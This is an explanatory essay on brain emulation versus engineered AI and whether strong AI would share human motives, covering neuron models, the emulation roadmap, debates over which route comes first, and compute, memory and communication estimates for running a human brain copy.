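# Would strong AI resemble the human mind? Brain emulation, engineered AI and the question of motives

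## What is brain emulation, and in what ways could an AI resemble a human mind?

Strong AI is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. Researchers might reach it by copying a human brain in software or by building a system that does the same tasks in its own way, and the choice may affect whether its motives resemble human ones. Most people now call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about how capable it must be. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects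 both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not meaningfully general and that Hassabis's wording excludes physical tasks such as locomotion. Because these definitions concern what a system can do, meeting any of them would leave open how the system works inside and which outcomes it steers towards.

"Strong AI" also has an older, different meaning. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other cognitive states. He argued against this claim by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. The man matches incoming Chinese symbols to outgoing ones and produces answers that pass for a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, which the original argument does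 not directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. A machine that can do the tasks would count as strong AI in the newer sense even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Brains do most of their signalling through cells called neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), puts the number at about 86 billion in a human, 70 million in a mouse, 140,000 in a fruit fly and 300 in the roundworm *C. elegans*. A neuron collects signals on a tree of fine branches (dendrites) and sends its own signal down a single long fibre (the axon). It has a small voltage across its membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. If the voltage rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open in a chain reaction, producing a pulse called a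 spike, in which the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. Since one spike looks much like the next, most of the information lies in when and how often a neuron fires.

A spike travels along the axon to a synapse, the junction with another cell. There it usually releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and slightly raises the receiving cell's voltage at an excitatory synapse, or slightly lowers it at an inhibitory one. A human neuron typically has thousands of synapses, some much stronger than others. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses.

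The strengths of synapses change with use, and this process, called plasticity, is how a brain learns. Under one well-studied rule, a synapse grows stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker when the order is reversed. Over longer periods, whole connections grow and disappear. A copy of a brain with its synapses frozen might therefore keep what the person knew on the day of the scan but never learn anything lasting again. Slower chemical signals, called neuromodulators, also alter how whole populations of neurons respond. One of them, dopamine, is involved in reward and the pursuit of reward, so a model that omits it may leave out something that matters for motives.

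Models of brain tissue differ in how much detail they keep. A point-neuron model ignores the cell's shape and tracks one or a few variables. The simplest version adds up incoming current, lets the total leak away over time, and emits a spike and resets when the total crosses a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into segments, each with its own electrical state, so signals arriving on the same branch can interact differently from signals on distant branches. Even more detailed models track individual types of ion channel or the chemistry inside the cell.

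### Emulation, and how it differs from simulation

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. In the field's foundational roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They took the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run programs written for an old one by reproducing the old machine's operations.

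In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, a system's state at time t, x(t), changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. The state produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for any brain model, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. They therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, an emulation of a person must say things she might well have said, but need not predict what she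 will actually say.

The full survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a diary. Suppose somebody trains a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, on one person's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, and it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than anyone would need to pin down the state of the brain that wrote it, and so the model can match the outputs while missing what produced them. (Many people use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neural tissue that runs forward in time, faithful or not. That is the usual sense in talk of simulating a mouse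 cortex on a supercomputer.)

How much must a model include before it counts as an emulation at all? Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor that they call a minimal brain emulation. The survey's website lists its criteria in a sentence. The model must

- cover approximately all of the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, and
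- run at the timescale of spikes.

The report and the website set slightly different thresholds for "approximately all". In the report, a model counts as "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of them across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that meets the threshold may still be a poor copy, because faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living brain.

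That sentence omits plasticity and neuromodulation, although the report grades models on both. This leaves a gap between a minimal emulation and strong AI, which would have to learn as it works. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success come closer to what strong AI requires. The lower levels are an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan. The higher levels require an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, then one that is recognisably a particular individual, and then one that could do everything required by some job normally done by humans.

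Whole brain emulation relies on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that there is a level of description, somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, below which details can be replaced by a summary without changing what happens above. Computers are built with such a level, so an emulator can reproduce the bits in memory without simulating the currents in the transistors. Turbulent fluids lack one, and if brains do too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

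### Brain-like AI and engineered AI

Brain-like AI borrows the brain's algorithms or architecture without copying any individual's brain. One example is Spaun, a 2012 model that could recognise digits, copy them with a mechanical arm and count. Its designers arranged about 2.5 million simulated neurons after the layout of human brain areas, but didn't use any person's connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to contribute to such work, with uses in pattern recognition and AI more broadly.

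Engineered AI is AI that people build or train to perform tasks, with no requirement that its parts match those of a brain. Today's large language models are an example. They run on artificial neural networks, which were named after and originally inspired by biological ones, so the border with brain-like AI is blurred. But the resemblance is slight. A typical artificial network ranks near the bottom on several of the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade brain models, since it has only one type of neuron and does not represent time. A system counts as engineered if its designers keep a component because it improves performance, whether or not a brain has anything similar.

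### Four ways to resemble a mind

"Would strong AI be like us?" is several questions in one. An AI might resemble a human in its behaviour, giving the same responses in the same situations; in its internal representations and algorithms, reaching those responses by similar steps; in its physical structure; or in its motives. A motive here is whatever steadily directs a system's choices towards some outcomes, whether or not the system feels anything. Searle complained that people credit thermostats and adding machines with mental states only because tools are extensions of their makers' purposes. This definition doesn't require settling that dispute, because one can find out which outcomes a chess program steers towards without deciding whether it cares about them.

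A classical chess program can behave like a grandmaster while differing in how it works, what it is made of and what motivates it. Both play strong moves, and someone reading the score of a single game might not know which was which. The program looks ahead through millions of positions, gives each a number, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best reply. The grandmaster recognises familiar patterns and examines a few promising lines. The program also runs on silicon rather than neurons. Its numbers direct every choice towards a won position and nothing else, whereas the grandmaster wants prize money and sleep as well as a win, and may go easy on a child.

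A human body does not guarantee the other kinds of resemblance, either. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person carries out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols represent moves. The operator has a human brain, but the program's algorithm determines the moves, and the operator's own wishes have no influence on them. If a grandmaster accepts a bribe to lose, her brain and her knowledge of chess stay the same, and only the outcome she aims for changes.

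Designers of an emulation try to reproduce the brain's inner workings, and they expect human behaviour and motives to follow. The emulation would not physically resemble a brain, and physical resemblance mattered a great deal to Searle. When critics suggested that a program might reproduce every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, Searle replied by imagining a man turning valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argued that the system would produce the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Even if he was right, the system would still produce the answers the speaker would have given, including those about what she wants and what she would do to get it. Predicting how a strong AI would act therefore depends on how closely its workings and motives resemble a human's, not on whether it physically resembles a brain.

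### The argument about motives

One line of reasoning connects the way people build strong AI to the motives that it will have. It runs in six steps.

1. People could reach strong AI by emulating a human brain or by engineering a system for the tasks.
2. An emulation spends computing on biological detail that the tasks do not need.
3. Research follows the cheaper route.
4. So most strong AI will be engineered AI.
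5. Human motives come from the structure that evolution gave the human brain.
6. So nobody can assume that strong AI will have human motives.

The division between brain emulation and engineering is partly a matter of definition. If "engineering" covers every method short of copying a brain, including brain-like AI, then there is no third option. Whether either method can succeed is still an empirical question. Under this broad definition, an engineered system might also have motives rather like ours if its reward machinery were modeled on the brain's.

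Whether emulation wastes computing is an empirical question. Answering it requires comparing the computing needed to run a copy, for which estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, with the computing needed to do the same work another way. Sandberg and Bostrom give an example from ordinary computing. To reproduce the result of a calculation, an emulator can skip the old machine's arithmetic routines and let the new processor do the sum directly. To reproduce the look of an analogue video effect, it may have to model the electronics closely. How much detail can be left out therefore depends on the task, and an emulation meant to be one particular person may be able to leave out very little.

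The claim that research follows the cheaper route is also an empirical one, about how laboratories and their funders behave. The relevant cost includes scanning, data and years of research as well as computing. The argument makes it only likely that most strong AI will be engineered, and it allows for some emulations.

Biology and psychology can test the claim that human motives evolved. It is open to dispute mainly over how much upbringing, language and culture contribute to those motives. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people pursue emulation in the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

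The last step is the conceptual claim that nobody can assume an engineered system will have human motives, which is weaker than the claim that it will lack them. Philosophers have offered separate support for this step in the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But the step also needs a premise that the list leaves unstated, that nothing else in the making of an engineered system reliably gives it human motives. Whether that is true of a system that learns from an enormous quantity of human writing is also an empirical question.

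## Why did some researchers expect brain emulation to come first?

In 2008, people who hoped to emulate a brain could list most of the remaining steps, unlike those who hoped to engineer a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote at the start of their roadmap that emulation had a well-defined goal, which researchers could apparently reach by extending current technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was.

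Their plan has two phases. Researchers first settle how much detail a model needs and build an automated pipeline that turns a sample of brain tissue into a running simulation. They then apply the pipeline to larger and larger brains, from a roundworm through an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal to a human. They can test the emulation at each stage. For instance, if they train a snail before scanning it, the emulated snail should still show the trained response. AI researchers had no comparable sequence of stages. Building a program that beats the world chess champion taught them very little about how far they were from one that could run a shop.

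Some of the technology would also improve whether or not anyone cared about emulation, because the mass market pays for faster processors and biologists want better microscopes. But few people were working on the steps specific to emulation, which mattered most, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or working out the properties of synapses from images. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that these steps were the hardest to forecast.

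Although emulation seemed the more predictable route, Sandberg and Bostrom named AI as a technology that might overtake it, and they called their roadmap a first draft. Sandberg later put the chance of emulation by 2064 at 50%, according to *Everything and More*, a sceptical paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The economist Robin Hanson wrote at length about what would follow if emulation came first. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain before they could make human-level AI. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a whole economy run by brain emulations, or "ems".

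### Copying without understanding

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the appeal of emulation to the science journalist John Horgan by comparing it to moving old software to a new computer. One way is to watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that works the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which lets the old program run as before without anyone having to understand how the program works.

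To do this for a brain, he said, people would need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He thought all three would probably be ready within roughly a century. They would not need to know why billions of these cells, connected in a particular way, enable a person to plan a holiday or get a joke.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the same distinction between knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and knowing why. An emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If both are right, the emulation should reproduce the brain's behaviour, even if the experimenters cannot explain it. They conceded that researchers need some broader understanding to know which data to collect and whether the emulation is working properly.

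They also described a tradeoff between understanding and computing. A model made of whole brain areas needs relatively little computing, but its builders must know what each area does, which is likely to be very complicated. A model made of molecules relies on well-understood mechanics but needs vastly more computing. Builders who don't understand the brain can, up to a point, make up for it with a bigger computer. Supporters of emulation accepted the extra computing, which people who make the argument about motives consider wasteful, because it meant they wouldn't have to understand intelligence first.

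### How slow AI looked

Whether emulation was worth its drawbacks depended on how long it would take to understand intelligence well enough to engineer it, and for many years progress in AI gave little reason for hope. Hanson, who had worked in the field from 1985 to 1993, guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that in twenty years the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. The most impressive demonstration at a conference he had just attended was a system that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true, and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video.

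Over the next few years Hanson put the same question to specialists in other areas. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling), Boi Faltings said that programs had passed human ability twenty years earlier. If 5 to 10% every twenty years is typical and the rate stays constant, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson himself concluded that it would take at least a century, and maybe many, so a century for emulation looked quick by comparison.

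This was weak evidence, though. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* describes the survey as small and informal, and notes that its result contrasts with many other predictions. Researchers also have no agreed unit for the "distance" to human ability, so a constant rate of progress is a guess. For example, $1,000 that doubles every year reaches about $1 million in ten years, but after five years it has covered only 3% of the distance. A straight-line extrapolation from that point would predict another 160 years instead of five. Between 2014 and 2016, four of Hanson's respondents did report that progress in their areas had sped up, while two reported that it had slowed.

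Hanson had a second reason for doubting that engineered AI would arrive quickly. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he argued that computer science progresses through many modest innovations and that mental work is extremely varied, so software should displace human brains gradually. He thought it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights and suddenly build a system that outdoes everyone at nearly everything. An emulation, by contrast, could do almost any human job once it worked at all. Large language models only partly fit this picture. Their makers improved them step by step, but a single training method produced systems that translate, write programs and hold conversations, which is not much like slowly accumulating separate tools.

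By then Hanson no longer thought emulation had to arrive first for his book to be useful. He put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80%, whereas in the book he had said at least 5%. He thought it would still be relevant if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income soon after they appeared.

### Aircraft that do not flap their wings

Tim Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, thought the idea that brain emulation would come first was close to a joke. He argued that engineered AI would arrive well before anyone could copy a brain, and that few people would then care about copying one, just as few people now want to build aeroplanes with flapping wings. Engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds or make water filters by scanning kidneys, and submarines don't closely resemble fish. Given this record, he wrote, it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned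 out to be much like human intelligence. He did not object to using the brain as a source of clues.

Tyler also rejected the comparison with old software. People write an emulator when it is simple compared with the program they want to move. In a brain, he argued, most of the complexity is in the fine structure of the cells and in the environment that shaped them, so the people writing the emulator would have to deal with it. Brains also have no clean division between program and hardware.

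His other objections were economic. Search engine companies, hedge funds and intelligence agencies were best placed to pay for intelligent machines, and he thought they wanted an enormous system with superhuman abilities rather than the equivalent of one more human worker. He also argued that a half-finished emulation would have no uses and so would attract little money. That last point seems too strong, since Sandberg and Bostrom expected even a complete parts list of the brain to help researchers, as genomics has helped cell biology.

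In an online debate, Tyler said he was more than 90% confident that engineered AI would come first. A critic thought this was too confident, because people as able as Hanson disagreed and advances in basic science are hard to predict. The critic granted that an engineered AI would probably be easier to build, but said this mattered only if people could easily work out what to build. An abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge, but that doesn't mean it came first. The critic said Tyler had to show that copying a brain is harder than understanding intelligence, and thought his essay never compared the two. Tyler answered that he didn't need to estimate either difficulty directly, because engineering almost always beats wholesale scanning.

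The aircraft comparison does show that people can reproduce an animal's ability without copying the animal. Wings of many shapes produce lift, and an engineer who can measure lift can improve a wing without knowing anything about feathers. If intelligence has similar general principles, its builders do not have to copy a brain.

The history of flight shows much less about which method will be easier or sooner. Nobody in 1903 could have scanned a bird cell by cell and run the copy, so the two methods never competed. Tyler's examples are also all engineering successes. In other cases, people used a natural mechanism long before they could explain it. Brewers, for example, relied on yeast for thousands of years without knowing what fermentation was. And a bird is only one solution to flying, whereas what people want from an intelligent machine depends partly on what humans are like. Another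 participant in the debate pointed out that a robot butler would have to know what words mean in a particular social setting, which no general principle of intelligence supplies.

Both sides mostly assumed that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Turing (1950) had already proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind, which would be much simpler than one that imitates an adult's, and then educating it. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil. Tyler came close to the same idea when he remarked that training could go very fast if the training data were on the internet. Emulation's main advantage was that it did not require engineers to understand intelligence, and it loses that advantage if they can rely on training instead.

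### Turing's Wager

Turing's paper is also the source of an argument that nobody could work out the brain's program in any practical time. Turing was answering the claim that humans cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He replied that failing to find such rules is poor evidence that none exist. To show this, he wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number, even in a thousand years.

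Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, applied this challenge to the brain. They argued that a brain takes in signals from tens of thousands of sensory receptors and processes them in far more complicated ways than any one programmer's code, so a complete mathematical description should take even longer to find. Turing made no estimate for the brain in that passage, but the arithmetic supports their argument. If each of the program's 1,000 units of storage held just one binary digit, there would be 2^1000 possible programs, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

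Supporters of emulation can reply that a scan looks inside the brain. An investigator who opened up the Manchester machine would need to read 1,000 units of storage instead of testing 10^301 guesses, and could then run the program on another machine without learning what it was for. Thwaites and colleagues accept that measurements inside the brain narrow the search, but they doubt that better imaging and faster computers will narrow it enough. Many mental processes are hard to describe mathematically, and neuroscientists have so far found only a tiny share of the equations. This is a serious objection to seeking a full mathematical account of the mind, but a weaker one to emulation, which needs equations for the brain's parts and not for face recognition or morality.

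Even understanding the parts can be difficult. Someone reading the Manchester machine's storage would also have to know what each instruction made the machine do, and emulating a brain from a scan likewise requires rules for how each kind of cell behaves. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but more than two decades later nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. The wiring diagram did not record whether each synapse was excitatory or inhibitory, and researchers found it harder to take measurements from the worm's neurons than from a mouse's.

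### Blue Brain, the "cat brain" and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempt to simulate a brain had good models of neurons but no wiring diagram. In 2005 IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale in Lausanne, Switzerland, began the Blue Brain Project to show off what was then the world's fastest supercomputer. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had his laboratory measure the electrical behaviour of many types of cortical neuron and model each type as hundreds of compartments. Because no connectome of the cortex existed, the team gave the model neurons a certain probability of forming a synapse wherever two branches touched. Seung noted that researchers had already found real connections that break this rule, and that incorrect wiring will make the simulation incorrect.

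Seung recalls that in 2009 Markram promised an audience a simulated human brain within ten years. Later that year Dharmendra Modha, who ran a competing project at IBM, announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, copying in reporters, calling the claim a scam and the simulation "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation".

The two men disagreed partly about what to count. Modha's model neurons were much simpler than Markram's. The New Atlantis, a magazine that often criticises claims about AI, objected that the IBM team had ignored almost everything below the level of the whole neuron without explaining why this was safe. If the team had simplified the neurons further, it could have simulated more of them and announced an "ape-scale" or "human-scale" brain, but the label would have meant just as little.

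Seung thought Markram's accusation also applied to Markram's own project, Blue Brain. Anyone can run a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain, and Blue Brain had no well-defined way to judge its success either. A finished simulation could be tested on whether it passes for the original, but that test is useless while the simulation is still nowhere close. Sandberg and Bostrom had recommended emulation partly because its progress was measurable. The intermediate checks in their roadmap depend on scanning a particular brain and comparing the model with it. Blue Brain, the most famous project in the field, was never checked this way because it modelled a generic piece of cortex.

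In 2013 the European Commission awarded €1 billion to the Human Brain Project, which had grown out of Blue Brain, explicitly to build an accurate mathematical model of the brain. Thwaites and colleagues report that the project had to scale back its plan to simulate a complete brain after widespread criticism from other scientists. Markram's ten-year deadline passed in 2019 without anyone having simulated a human brain in the sense he had promised.

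## How much computing would a running copy of a human brain need?

In the argument about motives, the computing an emulation spends on biological detail counts as waste. The amount depends mainly on how much detail a model of the brain's neurons and synapses must include, which nobody yet knows. For any chosen level of detail, though, the computing required is fairly easy to estimate.

A simulation moves forward in short time steps, typically a tenth of a millisecond. In the most straightforward approach, the computer updates every neuron and every synapse at every step, so the number of operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity is

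(N × a + S × b) / Δt

Here N is the number of neurons, S is the number of synapses, a and b are the numbers of arithmetic operations needed to update one neuron and one synapse, and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP (floating-point operation) and measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s. A machine with a tenth of the required speed would need ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

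Even the inputs to this formula are uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 synapses, as did Wang and Aimone (2024) in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses 170 trillion, about a sixth as many. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much detail each neuron and synapse needs.

### From point neurons to compartments

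Modellers call the simplest kind of spiking point neuron leaky integrate-and-fire. Between spikes it follows one equation:

τ du/dt = (u_rest − u) + R × I

where u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When u reaches the threshold, the neuron spikes and u resets.

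Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady input with R × I = 30 millivolts raises the voltage by 1.5 millivolts in the first millisecond and by slightly less in the next, because the leak now offsets part of the input. The neuron fires after about 22 milliseconds and starts again. If the input is half as strong, the voltage levels off at −55 and the neuron never fires.

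To run this on a computer, a programmer updates u in small time steps: new u = u + (Δt/τ) × (u_rest − u + R × I). Each step takes five operations if Δt/τ is calculated beforehand. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who also counted five operations per millisecond. Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, which tracks how the cell recovers after a spike. It takes about 13 operations per millisecond and can produce bursts and many other firing patterns that the simpler model cannot.

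The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which two physiologists derived from measurements on the giant nerve fibre of a squid, needs much more computation. It tracks how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes, and their interaction produces a spike with a realistic shape, without a built-in threshold. Izhikevich estimated that it takes 1,200 operations per millisecond. Shorter time steps make any model more accurate but require more computation, so Zanichelli and colleagues give ranges of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for leaky integrate-and-fire and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin-Huxley.

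Both of these models can treat the whole cell as a single point. A compartment model applies equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's to each segment of the cell and adds the currents between neighbouring segments, so a branch can produce its own local spike. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments. Two to five are probably enough in many situations, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but highly detailed models might need hundreds, and some researchers have used thousands for a single cell. Simulating individual atoms is infeasible, since even powerful hardware can usually simulate less than a few millionths of a second of molecular activity, and many important processes in neurons take milliseconds or longer.

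Synapse models also range from crude to elaborate. In the crudest, each arriving spike makes the current jump by an amount fixed for that synapse. In a more realistic one, the current rises and fades over a few milliseconds. The Tsodyks-Markram model adds a store of resources that each spike partly uses up and that refills over time, so a synapse may be briefly weaker after recent spikes. None of these models needs many operations per update, but even on the lower count, a human brain has roughly two thousand synapses per neuron.

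### Why the 2008 estimates differ so much

Sandberg and Bostrom did this kind of multiplication at several levels of detail. Their estimates for a human brain running in real time ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

| What the model tracks | Number of items | Operations per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
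| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of compartments | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Proteins and other chemicals in each compartment | 10^19 amounts | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| Where protein complexes are and what state they are in | 10^21 amounts | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |

(The inputs for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10^19, but a factor of ten hardly matters on this scale.)

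The more detailed simulation in the bottom row tracks 10^8 times as many items as the one in the top row. It needs 10^3 times as many operations for each item, because the rules are more complicated, and 10^4 times as many steps per second, because small things change faster. Together these make up the factor of 10^15. A further row, for the random behaviour of single molecules, reaches 10^43.

The width of the range reflects ignorance about the brain more than about computers. Each row gives the cost of an emulation if everything below that level can safely be summarised, which is the assumption of scale separation. If the averaged activity of groups of neurons is enough, the required computing has existed since about 2008. If the positions of protein complexes inside a cell affect what a person thinks, an emulation is far beyond any existing machine. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that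 if electrical models of compartments were enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of this century. (Joseph Carlsmith's well-known estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s answers a different question, namely how much computing would match the brain's abilities by any method.)

### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They worked out two cases that resemble what modellers do today, rather than covering the whole range again. The less demanding case combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose current rises and fades, and aims only at minimal spiking behaviour. The other, which they call moderately complex, combines five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with Tsodyks-Markram synapses, and would probably capture some of the processing within a neuron's branches.

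In both cases, a roundworm or fly brain could run on one modern graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel and runs most of today's AI. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but no larger than the largest that AI companies have already built.

The estimates are less encouraging for emulation than they sound, because both scenarios leave out a great deal. They omit neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may affect how neurons behave. They also omit long-term plasticity, and without lasting learning the copy would fall short of strong AI. The estimates cover only running a finished model. Fitting its parameters to measurements from a brain may take a lot of computing too, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

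### Counting chips

The 2026 essay estimates how many chips the moderately complex scenario would require. An AI model produced most of the appendix containing these calculations, so the arithmetic is worth redoing.

Simulating a five-compartment neuron takes about 3.5 million operations per second (700 per millisecond for each compartment), so 86 billion neurons need about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A Tsodyks-Markram synapse takes about 8 operations per step. At 10,000 steps a second, each synapse needs 80,000 operations per second, and 170 trillion synapses need 1.36 × 10^19. The total for neurons and synapses is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

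Synapses account for 98% of the computing a running copy of a human brain would need. Replacing the elaborate neuron models with the simplest point neurons would save almost no computing as long as the computer updates every synapse at every time step.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many AI companies have used, performs about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Dividing 1.4 × 10^19 by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 chips, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* rounds to 200,000. The calculation is correct if the chips always run at full speed.

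Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a much smaller machine would do, because they assume half-precision arithmetic, which uses 16 bits per number. They note that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at that precision, or about 10^15 per chip. At that speed, 14,000 chips would be enough.

The brain model requires as many operations as before, and only the assumed speed of the chip has changed. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed of a chip's general-purpose circuits, which would cut the count from 209,000 to a little over 100,000. The rest of the improvement comes from special circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers. These are ideal for the artificial neural networks used in AI, but a brain model can make little use of them because it has to update vast numbers of scattered synapses on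 an irregular schedule. The half-precision figure is therefore better read as a lower limit. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that memory, communication and software can make real running times differ from what peak speeds suggest.

### Memory and communication

These problems with memory and communication are more serious than the arithmetic. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single recent chip, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model's state would take four to seven of them.

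Reading the data takes time too. If each synapse in the human model takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, it must read about 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read roughly 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so this would take about 9 million chips, more than forty times as many as the arithmetic requires. Clever programming could reduce the number of chips by reusing data while it is still close to the processor, but probably not to the number needed for the arithmetic alone.

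Progress in hardware has made the imbalance worse. Every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of the connections between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply computing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and connection speed by 29. Memory capacity has also lagged. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, has 540 times as much memory and more than 42,000 times the processing speed.

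Connections between chips matter because a neuron on one chip may send spikes to neurons on thousands of others. Wang and Aimone explain that a parallel computer can easily update each neuron on its own, but the synapses require its parts to keep exchanging messages, and handling these messages soon takes more work than updating the neurons. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, a copy running in real time has to finish 10,000 rounds of calculation and communication a second. To run a hundred times faster than a person, it would have to finish each round in a millionth of a second, about as long as a single message takes to cross a network and return. Adding more chips would not shorten that delay, so many copies at roughly human speed are much easier to imagine than one copy that thinks a hundred times faster.

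### Leaving idle synapses alone

A programmer can avoid much of this work, because most synapses are idle most of the time. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its outgoing synapses receives one spike every 10,000 steps. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the computer can wait until the next spike arrives to calculate its current value. Modellers call this an event-driven simulation.

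Calculating the synapse's current state and applying the new spike takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, this replaces the 80,000 operations per second that constant updating needs for each synapse. The total for all synapses falls from 1.36 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Neuron updates are harder to skip, because the variables in a Hodgkin-Huxley model change continuously and their equations rarely have a convenient exact solution. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The new total is about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 44 times less than before, and about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic at 32-bit precision.

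Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to reduce the computing needed by several orders of magnitude, even with five-compartment neurons. They also point out that the savings shrink when neurons fire often or the network is densely connected, because keeping track of so many spikes itself takes a lot of computing. On the figures used here, however, the saving cannot exceed about 47-fold, because the neurons would still need computing even if the synapses needed none.

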